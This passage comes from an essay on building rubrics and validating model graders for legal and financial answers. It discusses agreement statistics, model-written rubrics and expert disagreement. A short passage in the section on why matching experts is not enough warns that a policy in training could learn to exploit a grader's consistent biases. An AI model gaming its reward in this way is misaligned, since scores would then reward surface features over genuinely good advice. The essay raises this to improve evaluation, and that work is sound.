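A reference answer can also narrow what a rubric accepts. One of the medical questions asks how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient in the first four hours. The reference answer calculates a full correction of 780 units, then recommends starting with a cautious 150. The model that wrote the rubric made "about 150" an essential criterion, so an answer that argued carefully for a different partial dose would fail that criterion. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *JudgmentBench* that the case for rubrics based on reference answers comes from fields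 where those answers are unusually clear-cut. In law, experts may dispute the reference answer.

### How wording admits or excludes good answers

Paper Instruments gives an example of why a criterion's wording matters. A note to a company's board has to tell the directors that they can now approve a forecast called v7 and a general position for investor presentations. It must also say that lawyers still have to clear the exact public wording and the projection tables. Three of six sample answers convey all this, in different words and orders. Two others each give only half of it, and the last only reports two valuation figures.

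An overfitted criterion requires the phrase "sole forecast basis" and requires the request for approval to come before the caveat about lawyers, so only A passes. All six notes pass a vague criterion, "Provides a useful forecast update for the board". The well-written criterion requires the note to separate what the board can approve now from what lawyers must still clear, and it lists the items in each group. A, B and C pass, and the others fail. A more capable verifier would not fix the two bad criteria, because applying the overfitted one correctly means rejecting B and C, and applying the vague one correctly means accepting D, E and F.

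Paper Instruments advises writers to state the substantive condition that earns credit, with the names, dates and thresholds needed to check it. It allows "and" within a criterion when the conditions are useful only together. The board note is an example, because a director who reads only the first half might approve too much. The paper uses "or" for equivalent ways of meeting a requirement and separate criteria for independent achievements. This is looser than PRBench's rule of one aspect per criterion, and probably more realistic.

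In *SoK*, a review of how to grade legal answers, Nagl (2026) explains that German examiners may not mark a defensible solution wrong if the candidate argues it consistently, though they can give fewer points to a weak argument. Nagl therefore recommends giving credit for arguments rather than bare results. PRBench's filming task departs from this advice by awarding 8 points for saying that the charge will probably fail. A lawyer who made all the same arguments but was less optimistic about the outcome would lose those points.

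### A rubric for the loan memo

The following rubric lets a memo earn full marks under either reading of "earnings".

| Criterion | Points |
|---|---|
| Justifies its reading of "earnings" from the contract's wording and the nature of the disputed $10 million, and answers the best argument for the other reading | 10 |
| Computes a ratio of debt to earnings that is consistent with that reading | 4 |
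| Warns what could follow if the lenders reject the company's position | 3 |
| Names the clause that sets the debt limit | 2 |
| States the recommendation first | 1 |

A cautious memo that reports a ratio of 4.2 and recommends a waiver can score 20 out of 20, and so can a bold one that defends 3.82. If a memo argues that only $6 million of the costs were one-off, earnings are $106 million and the ratio is 3.96, which earns the 4 points because it is consistent with that reading. A memo that declares "no breach" without mentioning the dispute gets at most 7 points, or a reward of 0.35.

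In *FinAutoRubric*, Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026) use a similar rule for financial research questions. Where the evidence supports several conventions, their rubrics list an accepted value for each, and an answer must give the value that matches the convention it adopts. In the loan memo, an answer that argued for the full add-back but reported a ratio of 4.2 would be mixing conventions and would lose the 4 points for the ratio.

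A memo might also argue badly for the add-back but then correctly compute the ratio as 3.82. It should lose points for the argument but keep the 4 points for the ratio. According to Nagl, German examination law likewise bars examiners from penalising an error again in the steps that follow from it.

The warning is worded as "reject the company's position" to cover both lenders who dispute the company's calculation and lenders who refuse the waiver or charge heavily for it. A more obvious wording, "warns what follows if the lenders disagree with the calculation", covers only the first case. A cautious memo already assumes a breach, so the lenders are unlikely to dispute its calculation. Under the obvious wording, such a memo could have lost 3 points for omitting a risk the company didn't face.

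Nagl describes a harder problem: one defensible path may have fewer steps than another. Suppose the rubric also gave 6 points for setting out the terms of a waiver request. A bold memo doesn't need a waiver. If those points count toward its total, it loses marks for a sound decision, but if they are removed, it can earn a perfect score for less work. Nagl leaves this to the examiner, who has to give both paths a comparable chance to earn points.

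A program can check the clause, and it can check the ratio once it is given the reading the memo adopts. Together these are worth 6 points. The justification and the warning, worth 13 points together, need judgement. With this rubric, the choice of recommendation no longer decides the grade, but half the points still depend on whether the verifier can tell a good justification from one that only sounds good.

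### Who should write the rubric?

Expert rubrics are expensive. Nagl reports that each item in PLawBench, a set of Chinese legal tasks, took about three hours of expert time, including the rubric. At that rate, 20,000 tasks would take 60,000 hours, or $12 million at $200 an hour. That is far less than the $380 million estimated earlier for having lawyers grade every answer in a large run, and developers can reuse the rubrics. The expense still explains the interest in having models write rubrics.

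Models write poor rubrics when they work from the question alone. In *RubricBench* (2026), people used rubrics to choose the better of two answers. They were right 92 percent of the time with human-written rubrics and 61 percent with model-written ones, where guessing would give about 50. For a model acting as grader, the figures were 83 and 54 percent. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026), a survey of rubric research, cites a case in which a naively generated rubric lowered GPT-4o's accuracy on a test of graders to 42.9 percent, from 55.6 percent with no rubric.

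Model-written rubrics tend to miss detail. *RubricRAG* (2026) found that models writing rubrics for medical questions captured the general intent but missed the detailed clinical criteria that experts include. These rubrics can also copy mistakes from the question. One chemistry question in Gunjal and colleagues' training data asks about "immulcifiers", which do not exist, and the model wrote a criterion requiring answers to explain how they work.

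*Evaluating Rubric Generation with Interventional Transfer* (2026) describes a more demanding test. The researchers altered answers so that they would fail or pass an expert's criteria, then checked whether the scores under model-written rubrics moved in the same direction. When the answers got worse, they failed 40 to 65 percent of the model-written criteria they had previously passed. When the answers improved, scores under the model-written rubrics followed those under the experts' rubrics less closely. This is a weakness if the rubrics are used as a training reward, because the reward has to increase when answers improve.

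Models write better rubrics with expert guidance. In Lee and colleagues' system for writing rubrics, experts write general guidance once, covering matters such as acceptable evidence and how to allocate points. For each new question, one model researches the expected figures, a model from another developer reopens the sources and recomputes the values, and a program enforces rules about the points. On three sets of finance questions, the resulting rubrics matched 61, 41 and 81 percent of the experts' own criteria, including the correct value. Rubrics that a model wrote in a single step matched 33, 33 and 46 percent.

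When Lee and colleagues ignored the values, the simpler methods covered between 47 and 95 percent of the experts' criteria. So models can often identify what to check without producing the right answer. If a criterion is only "states the debt ratio", answers of 4.2, 3.82 and 5.0 would all meet it.

Expert rubrics contain mistakes too, as Lee and colleagues confirmed in the finance benchmarks. They asked three analysts to compare expert rubrics with rubrics written by their system for 45 questions, without saying which was which. All three preferred the system's rubrics. The analysts worked in-house, so they may have shared the preferences built into the system. The researchers did not test whether the system's rubrics work as training rewards.

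Developers can also build rubrics from records of what users asked for. These requests are realistic and cost little to collect, but they cover only what users happened to ask. They also reflect each user's unstated preferences, as in the earlier example of the top ten medical technology companies. Paper Instruments decided against using them because of these preferences and because it would have had to recreate the exact state of each user's files and tools. It also rejected expert-written tasks as too costly to scale, and had models generate both tasks and rubrics. For an assistant that serves one person, however, developers need a record of that person's preferences, and Chen and colleagues describe a method that derives personal rubrics from it.

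Every source brings in somebody's preferences. According to Chen and colleagues, models favour surface features such as format and length and neglect unstated requirements such as feasibility and safety. An expert's rubric reflects how that expert practises. A cautious law firm and a bold one might accept all five criteria for the loan memo and still disagree about whether the warning deserves 3 points or 8. Lee and colleagues argue that financial institutions need their own rubrics because they define risk differently and permit different evidence.

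### Can experts put everything that matters into words?

A rubric contains only the criteria its writers were able to put into words. Yang and colleagues suggest that experienced lawyers recognise qualities such as persuasive force and strategic judgment in legal work but struggle to list them in advance.

In one study, a model wrote answers to 30 legal tasks at three levels of quality, and 51 practising lawyers either scored the answers with expert-written rubrics or picked the better of two. The researchers then measured how closely each method's ranking matched the intended order, using a rank correlation where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The correlation was 0.908 for picking the better answer and 0.150 for the rubrics. Picking the better answer was also faster, with a median of 1.9 minutes per judgement against 4.7. On about three quarters of the individual criteria,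 answers from different levels got the same score, so the rubrics mostly didn't measure what distinguished them.

These results exaggerate the difference somewhat. With only three levels to rank, the correlation for one task can only be 1, 0.5, −0.5 or −1, unless there are ties. The gap was much smaller for single judgements. The better answer won 66.9 percent of direct comparisons and 54.2 percent of comparisons by rubric score. The better answers were also usually longer. When the researchers reversed which answer was longer, they estimated that about 66 percent of the lawyers' above-chance preference for better answers was associated with length. Some of that may be legitimate, since thorough legal work often takes more words.

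The results also fit poorly with the idea that unspoken expertise explains the gap. Less experienced lawyers also did better with direct comparisons, and the advantage in single judgements was smallest among the most senior. Comparing two documents may be easier than scoring one. Nagl adds that the three levels differed in every quality at once, while real answers differ in which issues they address, and rubrics are designed to detect those differences. Nobody had checked these rubrics against graded answers either.

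Nagl defends rubrics mainly because they record reasons, which a bare preference does not. Those reasons can help a developer find out why a policy has started writing worse memos. A preference between two memos also doesn't show whether either was good enough, though this matters less in group-relative training.

In a Polish study that Nagl describes, a model graded three draft judgments using an examination committee's own criteria and the correct legal analysis, and gave them 85 to 90 points out of 100. The committee had failed all three for fundamental errors, with scores of 8 to 37. Nagl recommends that rubrics define such errors in advance, though nobody has tested whether that would have helped the model catch these ones.

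Direct comparisons can also help experts write better rubrics. A lawyer who prefers one memo can try to explain why, and the explanation can become a new criterion. Chen and colleagues describe several methods that use models to find criteria by contrasting preferred answers with rejected ones. Nagl would also reserve a few points, perhaps a tenth of the total, for merits the rubric doesn't cover, such as a sound solution nobody foresaw, provided the grader gives a written reason. In the loan memo that would be 2 points, enough to reward an inventive recommendation but not to make up for a missing justification.

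## How accurate is a grader, and how is that measured?

In the loan memo's rubric, 13 of the 20 points depend on a verifier's judgement, and there is no answer key for whether a memo "answers the best argument for the other reading". Researchers therefore check how far they can trust a verifier by comparing it with experts. At least two experts, working separately, mark every criterion as met or unmet on answers to a set of tasks, and the verifier marks the same criteria on the same answers. The researchers then compare how often the verifier agrees with the experts with how often the experts agree with each other.

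A model's rate of agreement with lawyers is hard to interpret without knowing how often the lawyers agree with each other. If two lawyers agree on 83 percent of criteria, the model has to disagree with one of them on the other 17 percent, so its average agreement with the two cannot exceed 91.5 percent.

### Raw agreement, kappa and macro F1

Raw agreement is the share of criteria on which two graders give the same verdict. It is easy to understand, but it can make a poor grader look good when most criteria are met. The table shows two invented cases, each with 100 criteria.

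| | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|
| Both say met | 60 | 85 |
| Both say unmet | 20 | 5 |
| Only the expert says met | 10 | 5 |
| Only the model says met | 10 | 5 |
| Raw agreement | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.52 | 0.44 |
| Macro F1 | 0.76 | 0.72 |

Case B has the higher raw agreement, but the other two measures are lower. Cohen's kappa subtracts the agreement that chance alone would produce. With $p_o$ for the observed agreement and $p_e$ for the agreement expected by chance:

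$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

In case A, each grader says "met" on 70 of the 100 criteria. If they assigned verdicts at random in those proportions, they would both say "met" on about 49 criteria and both say "unmet" on about 9, so they would agree on about 58. They actually agree on 80, which is 22 of the 42 possible agreements above chance, so kappa is 0.52. In case B, each grader says "met" on 90 criteria, and they would agree on about 82 by chance. They actually agree on 90, which is 8 of the 18 possible agreements above chance, so kappa is 0.44.

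Macro F1 is the average of the F1 scores for the two verdicts, "met" and "unmet", so both verdicts have equal weight. The F1 for a verdict is 2a / (2a + d), where a is the number of criteria on which both graders gave that verdict and d is the number on which they disagreed. In case B, F1 is 170/180, or 0.94, for "met" and 10/20, or 0.50, for "unmet", so macro F1 is 0.72.

In case B, a grader that marked everything "met" would have a raw agreement of 0.90, the same as the real grader, but a kappa of 0 and a macro F1 of only 0.47. *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025), which used models to grade research plans, reports a similar gap. The graders agreed more than 90 percent of the time on whether a plan was free of ethical problems, but kappa was below 0.25, mainly because nearly all the plans were ethically sound.

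One weakness of kappa is that it depends on how common each verdict is. A grader that recognises 90 percent of met criteria and 80 percent of unmet ones has a kappa of 0.69 if 70 percent of the criteria are met, but 0.53 if 90 percent are met. *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), on extracting legal issues from court decisions, has an extreme example. On one quality scale, two sets of scores were identical 78.6 percent of the time and never more than a point apart, yet kappa was −0.11 because almost all the scores were the same. Kappas from different benchmarks are therefore hard to compare. Comparing a model's kappa with the experts' kappa on the same answers is safer.

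### PRBench's test of three graders

Akyürek and colleagues ran such a test on 101 of PRBench's legal and financial tasks. Two experts and three candidate models graded GPT-5's and Claude Sonnet 4.5's answers to each task. The rubrics average nearly 18 criteria, so each grader must have given roughly 3,500 verdicts, which the researchers pooled before calculating agreement. Each model's figures average its agreement with the two experts, and the last column shows the experts' agreement with each other.

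| Measure | GPT-4.1 | o4-mini | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen's kappa | 0.605 | 0.603 | 0.535 | 0.589 |
| Macro F1 | 0.802 | 0.801 | 0.765 | 0.813 |

The two OpenAI models, o4-mini and GPT-4.1, scored slightly higher than the experts on kappa and slightly lower on macro F1, but gaps of 0.01 or 0.02 are too small to rank them. Claude Haiku 4.5 did worse on both measures. Akyürek and colleagues chose o4-mini for the benchmark because it was cheaper to run.

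A kappa of 0.6 leaves a lot of disagreement. If 70 percent of criteria are met, two graders with that kappa agree on about 83 percent of verdicts, so they disagree on about three criteria in a rubric of 18. The models disagreed with an expert about as often as the experts disagreed with each other.

Nagl reports a similar result from HealthBench, a medical test. On 34 criteria set by consensus among groups of physicians, GPT-4.1 agreed with physicians about as well as physicians agreed with each other.

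### When models seem to beat the experts

*Legal Research Bench* (Drozdov, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested newer graders on questions of US law. Three attorneys and three models marked 341 criteria across 45 answers. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each agreed with the majority of the attorneys on about 87 percent of criteria, compared with a human figure of 83.4 percent.

The gap in the results table does not show that the models grade better than attorneys. According to the table's note, the human figure measures how often two attorneys agree, while each model's figure measures how often the model agrees with the majority of attorneys. The paper's text, however, describes the human figure as agreement with the majority too. A majority is easier to agree with because it filters out individual mistakes. If each attorney independently gives the right verdict 90 percent of the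 time, two attorneys agree on 82 percent of criteria. The majority of three is right 97.2 percent of the time, and an equally accurate fourth attorney would agree with it on 87.8 percent of criteria. So a model exactly as good as one attorney could produce a gap like the one in the table.

The same data can also show the attorneys ahead of the models. Three people who answer yes or no either all agree or split two to one, so if pairs of attorneys agreed on 83.4 percent of criteria, the three must have split on about a quarter of them. Each attorney then sided with the majority 91.7 percent of the time on average, more often than any of the models did. But this comparison favours the attorneys, since each one's own vote helps to form the majority. The attorneys also split surprisingly often, given that Drozdov and colleagues only accepted questions whose answers were objective enough for attorneys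 to agree on.

*MA-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for military planning, uses a fairer method. Four planners graded the same 190 criteria. The researchers set aside one planner at a time and measured how well that planner and the model each agreed with the majority verdict of the other three. The model agreed with the majority slightly less than the planners did.

Averaging human scores, like taking a majority, can raise a model's agreement with humans above the humans' agreement with each other. In *FinTrace* (2026), a test of AI agents on financial tasks, a model's scores for the quality of final answers agreed with the averaged human score at 0.72, while the humans agreed with each other at 0.57. *FinTrace* attributes the higher figure to averaging, which cancels out the differences between strict and lenient raters that lower agreement among the humans.

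Some models agree with individual experts more often than the experts agree with each other. *FinResearchBench II* (2026) compared three models with three financial analysts, each with about ten years' experience, on 4,052 verdicts about research reports. On average, a model and an analyst agreed on 84.8 percent of the verdicts, while two analysts agreed on 81.1 percent. This can happen if the models make fewer mistakes than the analysts, or if they consistently use the most common interpretation of a criterion.

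The analysts disagreed with each other 60 percent of the time when the three models disagreed, but only 17 percent of the time when the models were unanimous. A developer could therefore use disagreement among the models to decide which criteria to rewrite or send to a person.

Papers can also report a model's agreement with experts without a human figure to compare it with. *LexRubric* (2026), a set of Chinese legal tasks, reports 79 percent agreement between a model and three legal experts, but Nagl found no figure for agreement among the experts. The table gives the kappas from these tests.

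| Test | Model with experts | Expert with experts | Same comparison? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Akyürek and colleagues, law and finance | 0.54 to 0.61 | 0.59 | Yes, in pairs |
| Drozdov and colleagues, legal research | 0.71 to 0.73 | 0.64 | No, majority against pairs |
| *FinResearchBench II*, financial reports | 0.69 | 0.62 | Yes, in pairs |
| *LexRubric*, Chinese law | 0.59 | Not reported | – |
| *MA-Bench*, military planning | 0.46 | 0.52 | Yes, majority of the other three |

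### How consistently do law examiners and financial analysts grade?

Human experts agree less when they give a whole answer one grade. In a 1968 study that Nagl describes, 17 American law professors graded the same essays without a scoring guide. The reliability of a single professor's grades was 0.58, on a scale where 1 means graders agree perfectly. The average of all 17 had a reliability of 0.96. Matching one professor is therefore a much easier test for a model than matching the panel's average.

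In a German study, 15 or 16 examiners graded each of 15 practice exams. They had a model solution but no scheme for allocating points. On the 18-point German scale, the highest and lowest grades for the same exam were 6.47 points apart on average. This gap grows with the number of examiners, so two examiners picked at random would usually be closer. In another German study, the spread was 5.25 points without a point scheme and 2.94 with one.

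Graders also agree more when the rules are explicit. Three Thai bar examiners had a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.36 overall and 0.75 where the grading regulation was explicit. Krippendorff's alpha measures agreement, as kappa does, but can handle more than two graders.

A model can more easily pass as an adequate replacement for a human grader when human graders often disagree. On LEXam, a collection of Swiss law exams, agreement among three experts was 0.49 by weighted kappa, a measure that counts large differences in grade more heavily than small ones. The model grader passed a test of whether it could stand in for one of them. Nagl considers this kind of comparison fair, but the model matched an expert whose grades often differed from those of colleagues.

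Financial analysts also differ in how they score work. In *ICBCBench* (2026), a benchmark for financial research, two experts' scores for the same work differed by 15.4 points on average. Models' scores differed from the experts' by 12.2 points and from each other's by 5.8. The paper calls this consistency between models "super-human scoring stability". It helps make scores repeatable, but it doesn't make them accurate. When choosing the better of two pieces of work, models agreed with experts 72.9 percent of the time, and experts agreed with each other 71.1 percent of the time.

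The graders in *FrontierFinance* (2026), which tests AI on long financial tasks such as building spreadsheets, were far more consistent, with a correlation of 0.986 between their scores. They disagreed mostly about whether a financial model was reliable and built to be easy to verify and maintain, and rarely about whether a number was correct. Similarly, two reviewers of the loan memo would easily agree on 4.2 but might well disagree about the justification.

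Model graders can also agree more closely with human graders when they are given the rubric. In *FrontierFinance*, the correlation between a model's scores and the experts' grades was 0.204 without the rubric and 0.627 with it. Nagl found that on German exams, GPT-5's weighted kappa with the human graders rose from 0.31 to 0.60 in criminal law and from 0.58 to 0.91 in public law when it received both a sample solution and the grading scheme. The same additions lowered GPT-5.1's agreement with the human graders.

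*BenGER* (2026), a benchmark of German legal cases, points out that a grader can correlate highly with human grades even if it is always too strict by the same amount, because correlation ignores constant differences. In an exam, such a grader would fail candidates who deserved to pass. It would do no harm in group-relative training, because subtracting the group's average reward removes any constant amount. A developer who wants to use the grades as a reward therefore needs to know whether the grader ranks answers to the same question correctly, while an examiner also needs the grades themselves to be right.

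### What kinds of mistakes do graders make?

Two graders with nearly the same kappa can make different mistakes. In the test by Drozdov and colleagues, GPT-5.4 had a kappa of 0.715 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had 0.726. False positives made up 5.6 percent of GPT-5.4's verdicts and 2.9 percent of Gemini's, while false negatives made up 7.0 percent of GPT-5.4's and 9.7 percent of Gemini's. The attorneys judged only about a third of the criteria unmet, so the false-positive figures understate how often each grader gave credit for an unmet criterion. GPT-5.4 did so for about 17 percent of the unmet criteria, and Gemini for about 9 percent.

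Drozdov and colleagues chose GPT-5.4 as the grader because it wrongly passed criteria about as often as it wrongly failed them, and it passed about as many criteria as the attorneys did. This makes sense for a benchmark, which has to get the average score right. For a training reward, it also matters which answers receive undeserved credit.

Similar legal concepts seem to be a common source of false positives. In *Evaluating Legal Reasoning Traces with Legal Issue Tree Rubrics* (2025), lawyers and models checked whether reasoning covered the legal issues in a court's judgment. The models were more lenient than the lawyers because they confused similar concepts. Smaller models were stricter than larger ones and agreed more with the lawyers. When grading the loan memo, a lenient grader might accept an argument that the $10 million was a non-cash cost, even though the contract only allows the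 company to add back one-off costs.

*RubricEval* (Pan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) sorts criteria by how hard they are to judge. It covers general instructions, such as ordering a list by publication date, rather than law or finance. Four models judged whether answers met each criterion, and the researchers dropped the criteria on which all four agreed immediately. If the models agreed after a closer look, the criterion went into an easy set. If they still disagreed, two other models reviewed their reasoning, and the criterion went into a hard set if those two reached the same verdict.

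Balanced accuracy is the average of a grader's accuracy on met criteria and its accuracy on unmet ones, so guessing scores 50 percent. GPT-4o's balanced accuracy was 84 percent on the easy set and 56 percent on the hard one. OpenAI's o3 scored highest on the hard set, at 85 percent.

How the researchers built the hard set affects these scores. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which scored 63 and 56 percent, were two of the four models whose disagreements defined the set, so it leaves out the criteria they found easy. o3 had an advantage because it was one of the two reviewers that supplied the correct verdicts. Two people checked 160 of the verdicts and agreed with 85 percent of them. The paper doesn't report how often those two people agreed with each other before discussing their differences, so the test can't show how the graders compare with humans.

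*RubricEval* shows that a grader's accuracy depends on how it is run. GPT-4.1 had a balanced accuracy of 82 percent when it judged one criterion at a time and explained its reasoning first, but 63 percent when it marked the whole list at once without explanation. The cheaper whole-list method also made scores depend heavily on the choice of grader. GPT-5.1 gave one model's answers 55 percent, while GPT-4o gave the same answers 80 percent. When graders judged one criterion at a time with explanations, the scores from three of them ranged from 62 to 74 percent. A published agreement figure therefore applies only to that model with those instructions, and a developer who changes either has to run the test again.

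### Agreement on criteria is not agreement on advice

Almost all of the kappas above measure whether graders agree that an answer meets a criterion, not whether they agree that the advice is good. Suppose a cautious lawyer and a bold one grade two loan memos with the five-criterion rubric. One memo recommends a waiver and the other recommends reporting 3.82. The lawyers agree on every criterion, so their kappa is 1, and both memos earn 20 points. The lawyers could still disagree about which memo the client should follow.

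In the study by Yang and colleagues, attorneys' rubric scores barely recovered the intended order of quality, which shows that this gap can be large in practice. The study also tested GPT-5.4 as a grader. Its ranking of the answers had a correlation of 0.20 with the attorneys' ranking when both used rubrics, and 0.38 when both compared answers directly. Even a grader that matched every attorney's rubric verdict would have measured quality poorly, because those verdicts were only weakly related to quality. Direct comparison is also an imperfect measure of good advice, because much of the attorneys' preference for the better answers was associated with length.

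Pooled agreement can mislead even as a measure of rubric scores, because it counts every criterion equally while the reward weights them by points. Suppose that a verifier and a lawyer agree 99 percent of the time on each of the memo's ratio, clause number and opening recommendation, 85 percent of the time on the warning, and 65 percent of the time on the justification. Their average agreement across the five criteria is 89 percent. But the justification carries half the points, so a mistake there changes the reward by 0.5, ten times as much as a mistake about the opening recommendation. Weighted by points, agreement is 80 percent. A developer should therefore look at agreement on each important criterion separately.

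### Why is matching the experts not enough?

A grader can agree with the experts and still be wrong, because the experts may be wrong too. Taking the experts' majority vote removes occasional individual errors, but not a mistake that most of them share. And if two experts agree with each other only moderately, a grader can agree with them just as often and still make many mistakes.

Human and model graders may also make different kinds of mistakes. Tired lawyers might each miss a different weak argument, while a model that overrates a confident tone will do so every time. Both kinds of error can produce the same kappa on a few hundred answers, but only the model's is consistent enough for a policy to learn to exploit. The answers in these tests also came from finished models, not from a policy being trained against the grader, so good agreement on them is weak evidence of how well the grader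 would score the unusual answers a policy may find over millions of attempts.

A grader can have a high kappa and still be useless as a reward. Suppose that 60 of 100 verdicts concern routine criteria, which 90 percent of answers meet, and 40 concern demanding ones, which 10 percent meet. A grader that ignores the answers and marks every routine criterion met and every demanding one unmet would be right 90 times. Its kappa would be 0.79, higher than any in the table of tests above. But it would give every answer to the same question the same reward, so the policy would learn nothing. Real graders are unlikely to be this bad, but part of a pooled kappa may come from predicting which criteria are usually met. When a grader is used for training, researchers should also report whether it agrees with experts about which answers to the same question are better.

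Nagl recommends another kind of test that doesn't depend on how often experts agree. The examiner takes a real answer, makes one controlled change, and decides in advance how the score may change. Padding must not raise the score, a paraphrase must not change it, and removing a decisive reason must lower it. For the loan memo, a developer could delete the paragraph that answers the lenders' best argument and check that the verifier deducts the 10 points for the justification. The developer could also replace the bold recommendation with an equally well-argued cautious one, which should keep full marks. Nagl found no study that had tested an automatic grader of legal answers with such defensible alternatives.

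## What can agreement show when experts disagree?

Suppose two lawyers grade the same loan memo, and one gives it the 10 points for its justification while the other gives it none. Every measure of agreement counts this as one disagreement, whatever the cause. The cause matters to a developer, who can correct a grader's mistake or rewrite an unclear criterion but can't settle an open legal question.

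### Carelessness, unclear instructions and principled disagreement

One of the lawyers may have been careless. Perhaps she missed the memo's answer to the lenders' best argument and would change her verdict if someone pointed it out.

The lawyers may also have understood the criterion differently. *A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy* distinguishes ambiguous instructions, which give too little context to infer what the writer meant, from vague ones, which rely on a poorly defined concept. The memo's rubric is vague because it requires an answer to the "best" argument for the other reading without defining "best". Naming the argument would probably remove this kind of disagreement.

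Or both lawyers may have read every word and understood the criterion the same way, but still disagree because they interpret the loan clause differently. Suppose the contract lets the company add back "one-off costs", and the company spent the disputed $10 million closing a factory. The bold lawyer counts the cost as one-off because this factory can only close once, while the cautious lawyer doesn't, because the company closes a factory every few years. This is a principled disagreement, and neither more careful reading nor a better criterion would end it.

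*Through the Lens of Split Vote* (2024), on divided votes among judges, uses "genuine ambiguity" for cases in which a court could justify an outcome through several interpretations of the legal sources. It distinguishes this from uncertainty about the facts, where the evidence is limited or contradictory. More evidence could show how often the company closes factories, but not whether "one-off" refers to the factory or to the type of cost.

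A developer can try to tell the causes of disagreement apart by showing each lawyer the other's reasons and asking both to grade again. This should remove slips and most misunderstandings of the criterion, so any disagreement that remains is more likely to be principled.

Without that step, the causes are hard to separate. In *Where Experts Disagree, Models Fail*, Floro, Dhorasoo and colleagues (2026) had two experts in French law read 1,015 pairs of a court decision passage and a Civil Code article, and decide whether the court had applied the article without naming it. The experts agreed on 66.6 percent of the pairs, for a kappa of only 0.33. One answered yes to 67 percent and the other to 50 percent, which suggests different standards more than random slips. The pairs were also unusually hard, because the researchers had kept only those to which OpenAI's o3 had answered yes.

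A third expert settled the 339 disputed pairs, siding with the stricter colleague on 73.5 percent of them. The researchers used the result as an answer key for testing models. Their best combination of models wrongly answered yes to 14.3 percent of the disputed pairs whose official answer was no, compared with 8.4 percent of the undisputed ones. Of its 66 false positives, 45 were on disputed pairs. One of the two original experts had also answered yes on each of those 45, so they count as errors only because the third expert sided with the other.

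### What a vote does to a principled disagreement

A majority vote works well for correcting occasional slips. But suppose nobody slips, and 55 percent of lawyers in the field favour the bold reading while 45 percent favour the cautious one. A majority of five lawyers picked at random will favour the bold reading 59 percent of the time, and a majority of 101 about 84 percent of the time. Adding voters makes the result more stable, but the result only shows which group is larger. Once the developer records the majority's reading as the correct answer, a reading that 45 percent of lawyers hold counts as a mistake.

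Averaging scores causes a different problem. If the bold lawyer gives a memo 9 out of 10 and the cautious lawyer gives it 3, it averages 6, the same as a mediocre memo that both give 6 and lower than a bland memo that both give 7. A model trained on such averages would learn to avoid strong positions, even well-supported ones.

### Letting graders mark every defensible verdict

*Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) proposes asking graders for a response set, in which they mark every reasonable option. Most tests instead use forced choice, in which the grader must pick one option, such as "met" or "unmet", even when more than one is reasonable. The paper calls this situation rating indeterminacy.

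Forced choice hides whether an expert would have accepted more than one answer. Suppose 100 lawyers judge whether a memo's justification is adequate, and 40 say yes and 60 say no. If 18 of the 60 would also have accepted "yes", then 58 lawyers think "yes" is reasonable. A developer who keeps memos that at least half of lawyers find acceptable would reject this one based on the forced choices but keep it based on the response sets. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (2025), an earlier version of the paper, defines the sensitivity parameter, β, as the share of "no" answers from raters who would also have accepted "yes". Here it is 18/60, or 0.3. The forced choices would be the same if β were 0, so no analysis of them alone can recover it.

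Forced choice can also make the wrong grader look best. Suppose lawyers consider both "met" and "unmet" reasonable for a set of borderline memos, but choose "unmet" when they have to pick one. Model A also accepts both verdicts but picks "met", while Model B accepts only "unmet". On forced choice, B agrees with the lawyers on every memo and A on none. On response sets, A matches the lawyers completely and B only partly.

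Guerdan and colleagues tested nine commercial models as graders on 11 rating tasks, such as judging whether a summary was fluent or factually consistent. None of the tasks concerned legal or financial advice. The researchers used each of several agreement measures to pick the best grader, then checked how well that grader decided which texts to block and estimated how many texts had a certain property. Graders picked by forced-choice agreement did up to 31 percent worse than those picked by agreement on response sets.

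For example, in the earlier eight-model version, GPT-3.5 Turbo came first on one forced-choice measure for judging fluency, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave the best estimate of how many summaries were fluent. Choosing GPT-3.5 Turbo would have added 28 percentage points to the error in that estimate. On another task, the top model on a forced-choice measure was the right choice. The models also settled doubtful cases very differently, with β ranging from about 0.1 to 0.53 on fluency.

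The main weakness of these experiments is that the existing datasets contained only forced choices from people, so the researchers had to assume values of β for the human graders. They took these values from the range they had measured in models. The results therefore show how large the effect could be if people settle doubtful cases much as the models do, but not how large it is among real graders.

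The remedy requires fairly little extra data. In the experiments, collecting both kinds of answer for just 100 items worked almost as well as collecting response sets for all of them. Guerdan and colleagues also recommend adding a "maybe" option where possible, with clear instructions on when to use it. For the loan memo, response sets would help show how deeply the lawyers disagree. If both lawyers mark both recommendations as defensible, they differ only in which they prefer, but if each marks only the one they prefer, they disagree about what is defensible.

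### Comparing a model with a person fairly

He, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *When Agreement Hides Disagreement*, show how pooling people's grades can flatter a model. Their data come from software engineering, where people rated summaries of code, the readability of code, and commit messages, the notes that programmers attach to their changes. The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha:

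$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

D_o is the average difference between two ratings of the same item, and D_e is the average difference between two ratings drawn at random from the whole set. Alpha is 1 when graders agree perfectly, 0 when they agree as often as chance would produce, and negative when they agree less often. For ratings on a scale, such as 1 to 5, researchers usually count large differences more heavily.

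Suppose three lawyers judge whether four memos meet a criterion.

| Memo | Lawyer 1 | Lawyer 2 | Lawyer 3 | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | met | met | met | met |
| B | unmet | unmet | unmet | unmet |
| C | met | met | unmet | met |
| D | met | unmet | unmet | unmet |

Each memo gives three pairs of verdicts. Of the 12 pairs, 4 differ, so D_o is 0.33. Half of the 12 verdicts are "met", so two drawn at random differ with probability 6/11, and D_e is 0.55. Alpha is therefore 0.39.

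Now suppose a model gives the same verdicts as Lawyer 2. The model agrees with the majority on all four memos, so its alpha with the majority is 1, while the lawyers' alpha with each other is 0.39. Comparing the two alphas makes the model look far better than the lawyers, even though its verdicts are identical to Lawyer 2's.

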